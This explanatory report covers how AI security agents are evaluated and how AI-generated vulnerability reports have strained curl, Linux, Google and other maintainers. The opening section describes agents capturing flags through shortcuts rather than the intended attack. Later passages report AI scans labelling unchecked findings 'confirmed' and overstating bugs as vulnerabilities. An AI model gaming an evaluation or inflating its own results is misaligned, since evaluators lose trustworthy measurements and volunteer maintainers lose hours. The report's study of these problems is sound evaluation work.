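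An evaluator can apply the second check here by running the exercise on a copy without the vulnerability. An agent that captures a flag there must have used another route. Suppose an agent gets the flag in 60 of 100 normal runs and in 15 of 100 runs on repaired copies. Some of the 60 successes are then probably shortcuts, but perhaps fewer than 15, because an agent has more reason to look for a shortcut when the intended attack keeps failing. The evaluator would still have to read the transcripts of the successful runs.

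Creating a new random flag for each run stops agents from looking up or calculating the flag, but not from looking up the attack.

InfoQ (2026) reports that MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding flaws, found 96% of the past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and 100% in another. If the model's training data described these flaws or their fixes, the model may have memorized some of them. Flaws that became public only after the model's training would make a better test.

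Even when an agent captures a flag without cheating, this proves only that one attack route exists. A penetration-testing client wants to know about every serious flaw, including those the agent didn't need to exploit.

### How the reports to curl changed

Open-source projects and bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have had to check many machine-written reports. From early on, curl received both good and bad reports. Of the six it received in one week of December 2025, two were clearly "AI slop" and one described a real problem, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

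The junk reports nevertheless took up so much time that curl closed its bounty programme on 1 February 2026. A bounty encourages bad reports because people can generate them almost for free and lose nothing when the project rejects them.

The quality then improved quickly. By April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described slop as no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

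The table compares five batches of claims. ITPro covers the first. The next three come from Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* and *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The last comes from a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, with figures from Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026).

| Claims | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share |
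| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty reports to curl within 16 hours, January 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| One engineer's week-long audit of curl, probably with OpenAI's models, June 2026 | 22 | 1 at the time | 5% |
| Scan of curl by Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| Forescout's study | 312 | 99 | 32% |

These shares do not show which tools are better. The June audit listed issues of varying severity, not only claimed vulnerabilities. By November, curl had also raised its threshold for counting a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability, and other tools had already found many of the easier flaws.

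Of the 45 rejected claims in the November scan, curl's developers classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. One claim's suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The claims came with programs that reproduced the problems. Such a program can show that the code misbehaves, but not that an attacker gains anything from it. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call the problems vulnerabilities.

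The Mythos scan's report described all five of its findings as "confirmed", and the curl team spent several hours on them. Three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. No person had confirmed any of the findings before the team received the report, so the word reflected only the model's confidence.

Junk reports remain a problem outside curl. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty programme for open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google gave no counts, so a direct comparison with curl isn't possible. Curl had no bounty by then, which may partly explain the difference.

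### Many reports of the same flaw

When many people run similar tools on the same code, they find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May 2026 that duplicate reports had made the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Two reports of one flaw may describe it in different words and include different proofs, so someone has to understand both before discarding one.

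Duplicates can also make an agent look more accurate than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. He studied the public list of findings from Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to Anthropic's models.

| Entries in the list | Number | Share |
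| --- | --- | --- |
| Validated, unique vulnerabilities | 5,276 | 72% |
| Duplicates | 1,654 | 23% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 6% |
| Total | 7,349 | 100% |

Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are correct, and Garrity questions how it treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. Counting every duplicate as correct gives 94.3%, so Anthropic may be doing something close to that. This would reasonably measure whether the model recognises flaws, but a maintainer reading the reports would learn of a new flaw from only 72% of them.

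### Who does the checking?

Forescout's automated analysis took about 10 hours. Validating the 312 candidates took about 80 hours, or about 15 minutes per candidate and 48 minutes per confirmed vulnerability. A faster agent would hardly shorten such a project, because validation took nearly 90% of the time.

Anthropic has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In October, it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, and its OSS Scanner also leaves the checking to maintainers. Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but they are often volunteers with little time. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer because they are harder to dismiss.

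Other organisations do more checking before they report findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, GitHub removed the duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then verified the findings by hand and worked out fixes. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws.

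In its separate auditing work, GitHub's Security Lab also has a person validate every report. Its researchers usually send the reports from their own accounts, answer questions and help test the fix. Stöckli believes this contributes to the lab's 95% fix rate. That figure is the lab's own, and it measures whether maintainers acted on the reports, not necessarily whether each flaw was serious.

AI reviewers can help separate real findings from false ones. GitHub's Copilot has several of them examine the same code change. The cheapest version publishes a comment only if enough reviewers flag the same problem, so it can miss a real bug that only one of them noticed. Another version has an additional AI reviewer check the findings, and Help Net Security reports that 75% of its comments pointed to real issues. That accuracy is useful for ordinary code review, but if a quarter of the claims in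 a penetration test were wrong, a person would still have to check each one.

To share the work more widely, the curl project has asked people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Anyone can then help assess a report or write a fix. However, attackers can read about a flaw before a fix is available, and the person who finds it has to judge its severity before deciding whether to report it publicly.

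### Serious flaws that passed the checks

Despite the false claims, agents have helped find serious flaws in widely used software. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used MDASH to look for flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Their 59 reports led to 38 fixes in the official code and 33 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In eight cases, the researchers demonstrated that someone with limited access to a machine could gain full control of it. The evidence is strong because the attacks worked and people outside the research team accepted the fixes.

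The vulnerabilities found in curl are mostly less serious, but the project had confirmed 81 of them in 2026 by November. Stenberg wrote in April that almost every security report now involves AI, so AI tools probably contributed to most of the 81. One vendor, AISLE, claims credit for six of the 18 vulnerabilities published with a single release.

An agent can also find a serious flaw somewhere nobody told it to look. Mind The Hack, a security company, had its agent Omnial examine the company's own systems for building and delivering software. Omnial followed one component into Microsoft's public source code and found a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. Mind The Hack's researchers reproduced the attack in a controlled environment and reported the flaw to Microsoft, which rated it "Important" and paid €15,000.

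Omnial went beyond the company's own code, but it did so by reading source code that Microsoft had published, which is very different from entering someone else's server. By this account, the flaw was real and the agent found it by permitted means. Microsoft's rating independently supports only the claim that the flaw was real. An outsider would need the agent's logs to check how the agent found it.
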